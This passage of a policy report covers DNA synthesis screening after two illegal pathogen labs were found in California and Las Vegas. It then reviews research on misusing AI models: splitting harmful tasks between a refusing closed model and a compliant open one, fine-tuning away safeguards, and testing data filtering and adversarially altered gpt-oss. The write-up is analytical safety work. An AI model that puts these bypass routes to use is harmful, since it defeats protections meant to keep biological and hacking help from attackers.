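In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer found an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse in Reedley, California. Howell reports that a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention inquiry identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. Police arrested Jia Bei Zhu, the man behind the business, in October 2023. According to the Nevada Office of Emergency Management, items from California had meanwhile been taken to Las Vegas, and late that year somebody moved them into a house on Sugar Springs Drive, a short-term rental with a property manager and paying guests.

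The material stayed there for about two years. Officials searched two homes on 31 January and 1 February 2026 after a tip that several visitors had reported becoming "deathly ill". Zhu's lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that his client, in custody throughout, had nothing to do with any laboratory in the house.

The contents were less alarming than the raid suggested. The FBI collected 1,266 samples, and the Nevada slides list 15 tested items and report influenza A and B. KTNV, a local television station, reports that most of what investigators recovered matched components of diagnostic test kits. The influenza samples were old, genetic sequencing showed that they were not engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. But Howell adds that many materials had degraded in poor storage, which limited what the laboratory could establish. Nobody has shown publicly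 that the contents made the visitors ill.

Howell stresses Zhu's business links to the Chinese state but concedes that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal. The court record so far supports the latter explanation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* reports that a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, for fraudulently selling more than a million COVID tests and lying to the FDA.

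However, the case showed that detection was weak. A building inspector found one laboratory by chance, and people who felt sick led police to the other. Zhu and his associates had bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers, but neither discovery resulted from a supplier's concern. A congressional committee that investigated Reedley concluded that nobody knows how many similar laboratories exist because "there is no monitoring system in place".

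Finding such a laboratory can also be expensive for a town. According to a newspaper report republished by the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, disposing of the Reedley material cost $350,000. The city recovered its costs through an old local ordinance, without a federal grant, and the city and county then had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed goods. A smaller town might reasonably hesitate to investigate a suspected laboratory if it could face similar expenses.

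Capitol Releases lists a House bill that would strengthen oversight of dangerous pathogens and high-containment laboratories. A Senate companion followed the Las Vegas raid. Regular evaluation of high-containment laboratories would do little about an unlisted laboratory in a rented house. Training local officials to recognise hazardous laboratories, which Howell recommends through a separate bill, is better suited to cases like the two discoveries.

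### Why governments turned to suppliers

Monitoring DIY biologists is hard because there are many of them, most are harmless, and a laboratory can fit in a spare room. There are far fewer suppliers of synthetic DNA. They receive orders as text, make the molecules and post them to an address, so they see both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Oversight at the supplier is a control on the physical step in the worked example of a knowledge step and a physical step.

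*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the start of screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Private groups wrote screening software in the following years. In 2009, leading DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily agreed to check their orders and customers, partly because a disaster involving one company's product would have hurt them all.

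### How a supplier screens an order

A supplier first checks the sequence of chemical letters (nucleotides) that the customer wants, using software that compares it with databases of known organisms. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the 2024 US framework defined a "sequence of concern" as one whose best match belongs to a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists. It made an exception for sequences identical to those in unregulated organisms, because dangerous and harmless organisms share a lot of DNA.

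A match does not mean the supplier should refuse the order. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests routinely work on dangerous organisms, so most flagged orders probably come from legitimate scientists. The supplier therefore also checks whether the person and the organisation are real and whether the order makes sense for their work. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, which is US health department guidance, says suppliers should verify every recipient of a sequence of concern, including both the scientist who will use it and the office that pays.

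Suppliers' customer checks are hardest when the buyer is an amateur, who may not have a university researcher's institutional address, biosafety officer or list of publications. Community laboratories can help by ordering on their members' behalf, which gives the supplier an organisation to check and the laboratory a reason to ask what the order is for.

The supplier also keeps records, for at least eight years under the newest US policy. These records let investigators trace an incident back to a customer, though they don't stop a shipment. The Istanbul distributor in the drone investigations had no such records.

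If an employee reviews a flagged order and still has doubts, the supplier can ask for more information, refuse the order or refer it to the authorities. Under the new US policy, the screening services will also report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. If officials have time to read these reports, they could spot a pattern that no single company would see.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group that favours mandatory screening, reports that recent audits found gaps in customer checks at several American companies. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) recounts how researchers led by Microsoft found gaps in the screening software, and how its developers then closed most of them. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a later test of four updated tools, which found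 that two performed well from the start and that upgrades improved the others.

The software results are fairly encouraging because a developer can repair a tool for all its users at once, which isn't possible with an open-weight model. Customer checks may be harder to fix because they depend on staff at each company asking questions that could lose the company a sale.

### Machines and suppliers outside the checks

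A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's laboratory, so after the sale no supplier need see what the owner makes. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that such machines have existed since the 1980s, but that newer ones make longer pieces and avoid some hazardous chemicals. They still make only short pieces, so someone without considerable skill can't yet use one in place of a commercial supplier. The association expects their capacity to keep growing.

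Under the new US policy, a DNA synthesis machine sold to a federally funded laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited offline use allowed under approved conditions. This resembles New York's plan for 3D printers, but screening is more promising for DNA than for gun parts because a long stretch of a pathogen's genome usually resembles that pathogen more than anything else, whereas a gun barrel looks like any other tube. AI tools that design new proteins weaken this advantage, because a new protein can work like a known toxin without resembling it.

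Machines already in laboratories are a gap in both schemes. The US policy covers only new devices, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in an interview reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Owners can also resell machines, and the Arms Control Association wants them to report every transfer to a government agency.

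Some suppliers don't screen at all. In 2017 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimated that its members had about 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that adoption of screening is still uneven and that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

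*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. How much protection 80 per cent coverage gives depends on what the buyer knows. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen and that each catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of being caught on the first attempt, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid being caught by ordering from them.

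Monrad and colleagues therefore also want "strategic ambiguity", meaning that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which companies would let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with certification, because the US government plans to publish a list of approved suppliers so that scientists know where they may buy, and anyone can see which companies are missing. An unlisted company may still screen carefully, so the list doesn't fully reveal which companies are lax. Still, screening by every company would work better than secrecy.

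### From voluntary screening to the 2026 US policy

The US health department first issued guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but neither version was binding. The Biden administration's 2024 framework added a financial incentive by telling recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework, though suppliers largely certified their own compliance.

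That requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. The August deadline passed without a replacement. The Arms Control Association reported that the National Institutes of Health said it would follow the 2024 version while other organisations waited, so for a while it was unclear which rule applied.

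The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy will take full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides using a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

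The move away from self-certification is probably the biggest improvement. NIST will write the standards and run its own tests of screening services and suppliers. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will maintain the supplier list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. University purchasing offices will therefore have a strong reason to enforce the policy.

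The policy applies only to federally funded work, so private companies, community laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. A later administration can also rewrite it, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties. Drew Endy of Stanford, whom 王 quotes, welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work in so little time.

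### The bills in Congress and California's law

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover the private market too. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, applies to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and to anyone who sells them synthesis equipment. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write regulations with these main duties:

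- Suppliers must screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern.
- They must verify the identity and legitimacy of their customers.
- They must be able to share information on suspicious orders, with privacy protections, so that someone can detect a purchase spread across several companies.
- They must undergo audits and unannounced tests, with a grace period to fix failures.

The sharing requirement addresses the weakness that kept sellers of drone parts from connecting their warning signs. A court could order an individual violator to pay up to $500,000 and a company up to $750,000. Those sums would hurt a small supplier but have little effect on a large one. Losing its certification and its federally funded customers would probably matter more to a large supplier.

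The bill also includes provisions meant to limit the burden on lawful users. Suppliers could offer faster review to institutions with a good record (the bill's example is universities), and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. A community laboratory might qualify for faster review after some years of orders, but a lone amateur probably would not.

Neither S. 3741 nor a related bill, H.R. 10197, had passed by mid-November 2026. H.R. 10197 went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge them into one bill for the next Congress. The Initiative also wants to extend the duties to American companies' foreign customers, whom S. 3741 leaves out.

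In July 2026 the House passed a milder alternative, H.R. 3029, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", by supporting voluntary standards. Good standards would make any later mandate easier to apply, but the suppliers that cause most concern are the least likely to adopt them voluntarily.

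California has gone further than Congress. A law of 30 September 2026, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), bars DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop machines from producing or selling in the state unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and publish a statement saying so. Violations can cost up to $5,000 a day. Unlike the federal policy, the law protects against private buyers' use of unscreened suppliers. But it refers to the September 2024 version of the framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after the law was enacted. Until legislators update the reference, a company that sells to both federally funded and private customers in California may have to satisfy two standards.

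### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of a European Biotech Act. Throughout the single market, suppliers would have to check both orders and customers, regardless of who funded the research. The proposal cannot bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, and they can still change it substantially.

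The United Kingdom published screening guidance for suppliers and users on 8 October 2024, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The guidance carries no penalty for a company that ignores it. British law is stricter about laboratories, since anyone who wants to genetically modify organisms must first notify the Health and Safety Executive of the premises.

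In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. Franz puts the US share of the world market at 55 per cent, which makes this plausible for large exporters. A supplier that sells only in its own region would not have this incentive.

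### The dispute over mandatory screening

Critics worry first about cost. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), who favour a mandate, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar result in the United States. Any such ratio depends heavily on a guess about very rare events. If screening cost £10 million a year and a deliberate epidemic would cost £100 billion, screening would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of an epidemic by one in 10,000, a change too small to measure. Still, the calculation shows that a modest cost is easy to justify if the danger is real at all, and some screening software is free.

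A related worry, which Hopkins lists among the main policy risks, is that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The Office of Sen. Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) lists the big suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters, along with Aclid, which sells screening software. Their support is good evidence that screening is workable for companies of their size, but they also stand to gain from it. Supporters answer that the present arrangement is unfair to careful companies, which pay for checks that careless rivals skip. Both points can be true, and the effect on small suppliers will depend mostly on how much certification costs.

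Amateurs would likely face delays and refusals. A supplier that has to justify each sale may decide that a hobbyist's small order isn't worth the trouble, even if the sequence is harmless. The exemption in S. 3741 would help with the simplest orders. If ordering became too difficult for community laboratories, some members might work alone, where nobody would give them safety advice.

Support for a mandate is nonetheless broad. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) backs S. 3741, arguing that many leading American companies already do what it would require. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials made a similar appeal in June. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that participation must become compulsory and the technology must improve, because conventional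 software works best on threats that resemble known ones.

Screening DNA synthesis orders can control only some routes to a dangerous organism. Gronvall told *Science* that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. The Reedley pathogens came from suppliers of biological samples, so DNA screening would not have caught them. Howell wants buyers of a wider range of pathogens to identify themselves and report their purchases. Gronvall still considers DNA screening necessary, but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

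## Experiments on combining, modifying and using AI models

Most evidence about drones, printed guns and amateur biology comes from cases that happened to be noticed. Researchers can study AI models more systematically by adding or removing one component at a time and measuring what changes. Some experiments measure what combined or modified models can do, and others measure what people can do with a model's help.

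### Two models together

Companies have mostly tested models for misuse one at a time. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran the first controlled test of whether that is enough. They paired capable closed models that refused harmful requests with less capable open-weight models that mostly complied. Each model might pass a safety test alone, the closed one because it refuses and the open one because it fails at the harmful task.

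One task was to write a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw. The test had 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 items in total. Every model tried the items alone, and every open model also tried them paired with a closed one. As a control, single models worked through the task in the same stages as the pairs, so working in stages could not by itself explain a pair's advantage.

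Meta's Llama 2 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus together succeeded on 42.7 per cent of the items, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for Llama alone and none for Opus alone. Opus produced nothing harmful in the process, so better refusal training would not have stopped the pair.

| Open model | Best success rate alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
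| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The best-known pair also gained the most. Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak to make much use of the help, while Mixtral could already do a quarter of the items and gained only six points. Pairs also did better than single models at writing hacking scripts, writing manipulative tweets and making explicit images.

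The largest gain is too big to be due to chance. With 300 items, the 95 per cent interval around 42.7 per cent is about 37 to 48 per cent. Even if the three flaws for each problem are counted as a single observation, the interval widens to about 33 to 52 per cent.

The grading is a bigger worry, because GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Paying experts to read 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. When *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) planted mistakes in good answers to a different set of tasks, a common AI grading method caught only 10.5 per cent of them, and the paper's improved method caught 50.9 per cent. A lenient grader might have favoured the pairs in the 2024 test, since a stronger model's code probably looks more polished. Claude 3 Opus also wrote the problems, which may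 have given it an advantage. All the models are long out of date, so the exact figure of 43 per cent doesn't mean much now, but the jump from 3 per cent is too large to blame on the grader alone.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with newer models and 50 biology questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly and about 45 per cent when combined with a small open model. OpenAI's o3-mini, which refused much less often, improved only from 78 to 82 per cent.

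This gap results partly from how Brown and colleagues chose their questions. They started with 4,800 machine-written candidates and kept those that weak models got wrong, safeguarded models refused, and several unrestricted models answered the same way. This is a sensible way to test whether combining models can matter, but it doesn't measure how often it matters in practice. The answers counted as correct were also just those the unrestricted models agreed on.

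The gain was similar when Brown and colleagues replaced the small model with other leading open models. The gain should still shrink as open models improve, because an open model that can answer a question alone doesn't need to be combined with another model. If open models stay nearly as capable as closed ones, the combination problem may become less important than the simpler problem of what an open model can do by itself.

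For now, closed models can also permanently strengthen open ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open model on harmless answers from a safeguarded closed model. They found that this narrowed the gap between the open model and an unrestricted closed one by about 40 per cent on a set of dangerous tasks.

Developers of closed models could possibly defend against this by looking for suspicious patterns across all of a customer's requests. Brown and colleagues found this approach promising, though a customer can spread requests over several accounts. The developer of the open model can't use this defence because they don't see any of the requests.

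### Safeguards meant to survive publication

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned nearly everything it knows. This later training tends to hide abilities rather than remove them. Researchers have repeatedly undone such safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where each step is one small adjustment to the model's weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of AI models from the start. They trained several models of identical design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. More than nine in ten documents were not flagged and stayed in the training text. The strict version of the filter discarded every flagged document. A milder version had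 a small language model recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with exam questions that are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original exam, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

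The researchers then tried to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke the added safeguards but did not affect the filtering. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore remove added safeguards by accident.

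These results are impressive compared with earlier work, but each run of the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much. Since everyone can use a single altered copy, the cost of making one has to be high enough to deter the richest person willing to share it.

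### Why filtering leaves a combination problem

A model can use information it never learned if the user provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model, and the filtered models did well when given a short passage containing each answer. In effect, filtering removes one component, the knowledge, and the user supplies a substitute. The other component is the general ability to read and reason, which makes the model useful to everybody.

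Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, stopped the models from using the passages. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, along with other added safeguards. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with outside passages, every defence they had tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

This test probably overstates the weakness somewhat, because someone had already found the right passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person can find it without the model. Still, finding a document is often easier than understanding it, and a model that can explain a hundred specialist papers to a beginner adds more than a search engine does. Filtering is therefore most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or hard to combine from separate sources.

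The researchers also tried training models on deliberately false biology, hoping this would work better than only filtering the subject out of the training data. It didn't, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

The evidence for filtering training data got stronger in 2026. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing safeguards added after training. Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. For example, the training data for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

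The largest reported improvement comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). While training a model on filtered text, they repeatedly adjust its weights to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, for which they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Fine-tuning a model with a billion weights to match an unfiltered one on medical text then took more than 20 times as much data as it did after filtering alone. The trade-off between suppressing medical knowledge and preserving the knowledge they wanted to keep also improved as the models got bigger, which is encouraging because many safety methods look good only on small models.

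A factor of 20 matters a great deal if undoing the filter costs $50,000 but hardly at all if it costs $50. Making the model harder to teach also doesn't directly hinder a user who supplies the documents, because that user doesn't need to teach it anything. Filtering will probably also work less well for hacking than for biology, because a model learns to break software largely from the same material that teaches it to write it.

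Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Some concern tamper resistance, while others concern how to test the models and track what happens to them after release.

### Testing a model as a hostile user might change it

Testing a model only in its published form reveals little about what people can do after altering it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore altered gpt-oss themselves before OpenAI released it in August 2025. They imagined an adversary who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

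OpenAI's researchers first produced a version of the model that refused almost nothing and was otherwise as capable as before. They then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions. To assess marginal risk, the researchers compared them with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with leading open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

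The altered model scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made hardly any difference to its hacking ability, and neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network intrusions without hints.

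According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that an altered version of gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

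This was a much better test than counting how often the published model refuses, but the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals to set an upper limit on what an attacker could get from it. If the safeguards on the public version work even moderately well, most attackers get less than this limit. An open model with its refusals removed could then add to the danger even if it scored below o3. The comparison with other open models is more informative, and the researchers erred on the side of caution by not giving those models the same extra training.

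Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that they did not try putting back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out or combining gpt-oss with other models. The 2024 experiment had already shown that such combinations could matter. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back, and none measured what a person could do with the model.

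They also found that milder filtering may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it removed hazardous material and roughly halved several biology data sets. The model's biology scores were still in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model trained without the halving. One difference from the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is that halving a data set leaves documents from which a model can still learn the subject.

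Finally, the test supported a decision that OpenAI can't reverse, so a better test six months later would have come too late to change it. A staged release gives testers more time, but they still have to stop testing at some point.

### Can a beginner do the laboratory work?

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written questions about laboratory problems. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A person who asks such a model for advice still has to choose materials, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. Some of this work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put in writing.

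Active Site, a non-profit, tested this directly in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

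The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is this wide because there were only nine successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and Hong and colleagues report its predictions as 12 and 27 per cent. Both the researchers and the forecasters had underestimated the difficulty. At the observed rates, the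 trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about the strongest conclusion it can support.

The smaller measures mostly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More people with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result,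 but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with access to AI considered it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while people without access became more confident that it would have helped them.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

AI makes a much clearer difference when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is nearer 3.4. AI made no clear difference on one test, which required long written answers.

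*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. A later look at the Active Site records complicates the obvious explanation for this difference, which is tacit knowledge.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. Before doing any hands-on work, participants had to make some choices that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the physical part from 21 per cent to as much as 41 per cent.

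The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made those mistakes, and they coped better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received good advice and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who saw through bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three tasks. Still, the 2025 trial is a poor guide to how much current models would help a beginner, and it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that the need for hands-on skill will stop novices.

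In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further and argue that inexperience is a weak form of security, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But only about one participant in seventeen completed all three core tasks, even in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked. The barrier evidently varies a lot between skills, and the term "tacit knowledge" is too broad to settle how high it is.

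### Persistence, organisation and later tools

Random assignment separates the effect of AI from other factors. People who choose to use AI in a laboratory may be keener or better informed than people who don't, and assigning them at random removes that difference on average. Without random assignment, as with armed groups in the Sahel, nobody can say how much of a group's success came from training and how much from money or motivation.

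To get clear results, researchers have to fix conditions that a real attacker could change. Active Site's participants had at most 156 hours and were not allowed to study at home. They were paid by the hour and were not working for a cause. A determined attacker who failed in the eighth week could start again, but a trial participant could not. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional hacking challenges. That many attempts might be practical when searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably attract attention on somebody else's live network.

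Participants also worked alone, whereas the Islamic State had buyers, technicians and pilots. Twelve of the 77 people with AI (16 per cent) succeeded at the task that Rodriguez and colleagues examined. A random team of five from that group would have had about a 57 per cent chance of including at least one person who could do it. A team can assign each job to whoever is best at it, so individual completion rates underestimate what an organised group could do. However, the trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real group would have to obtain without alerting anyone. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these two effects is larger.

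Larger trials are possible, even before a model's release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one that compared access to a pre-release model with access to the internet, using 527 red teams (testers who play the adversary) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. More participants would have narrowed the intervals in Active Site's trial, but would not have stopped the technology from changing while it ran. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the participants finished with different models from the ones they started with.

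Worst-case tests go out of date in the same way. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can now combine it with search tools, biology software and other AI models from late 2026, which OpenAI could not have included in its test.

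## How capable released models are and what misuse has been observed

Other open-weight models have overtaken gpt-oss since OpenAI published it in August 2025. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gives gpt-oss about 141 points on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published eight months after gpt-oss, has about 152. That gap is larger than the one between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot has since published two models stronger than Kimi K2.6.

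### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well, and calculate the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. "Two months" and "three months" are therefore both correct for this pair of models, depending on the date used. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

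Epoch AI also estimated the lag for hacking alone in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute measured models' hacking ability with its own tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
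|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

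The difference between public and secret questions is probably the most important one in the table. Public questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on famous tests. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed models, public tests will make the lag look shorter than it is.

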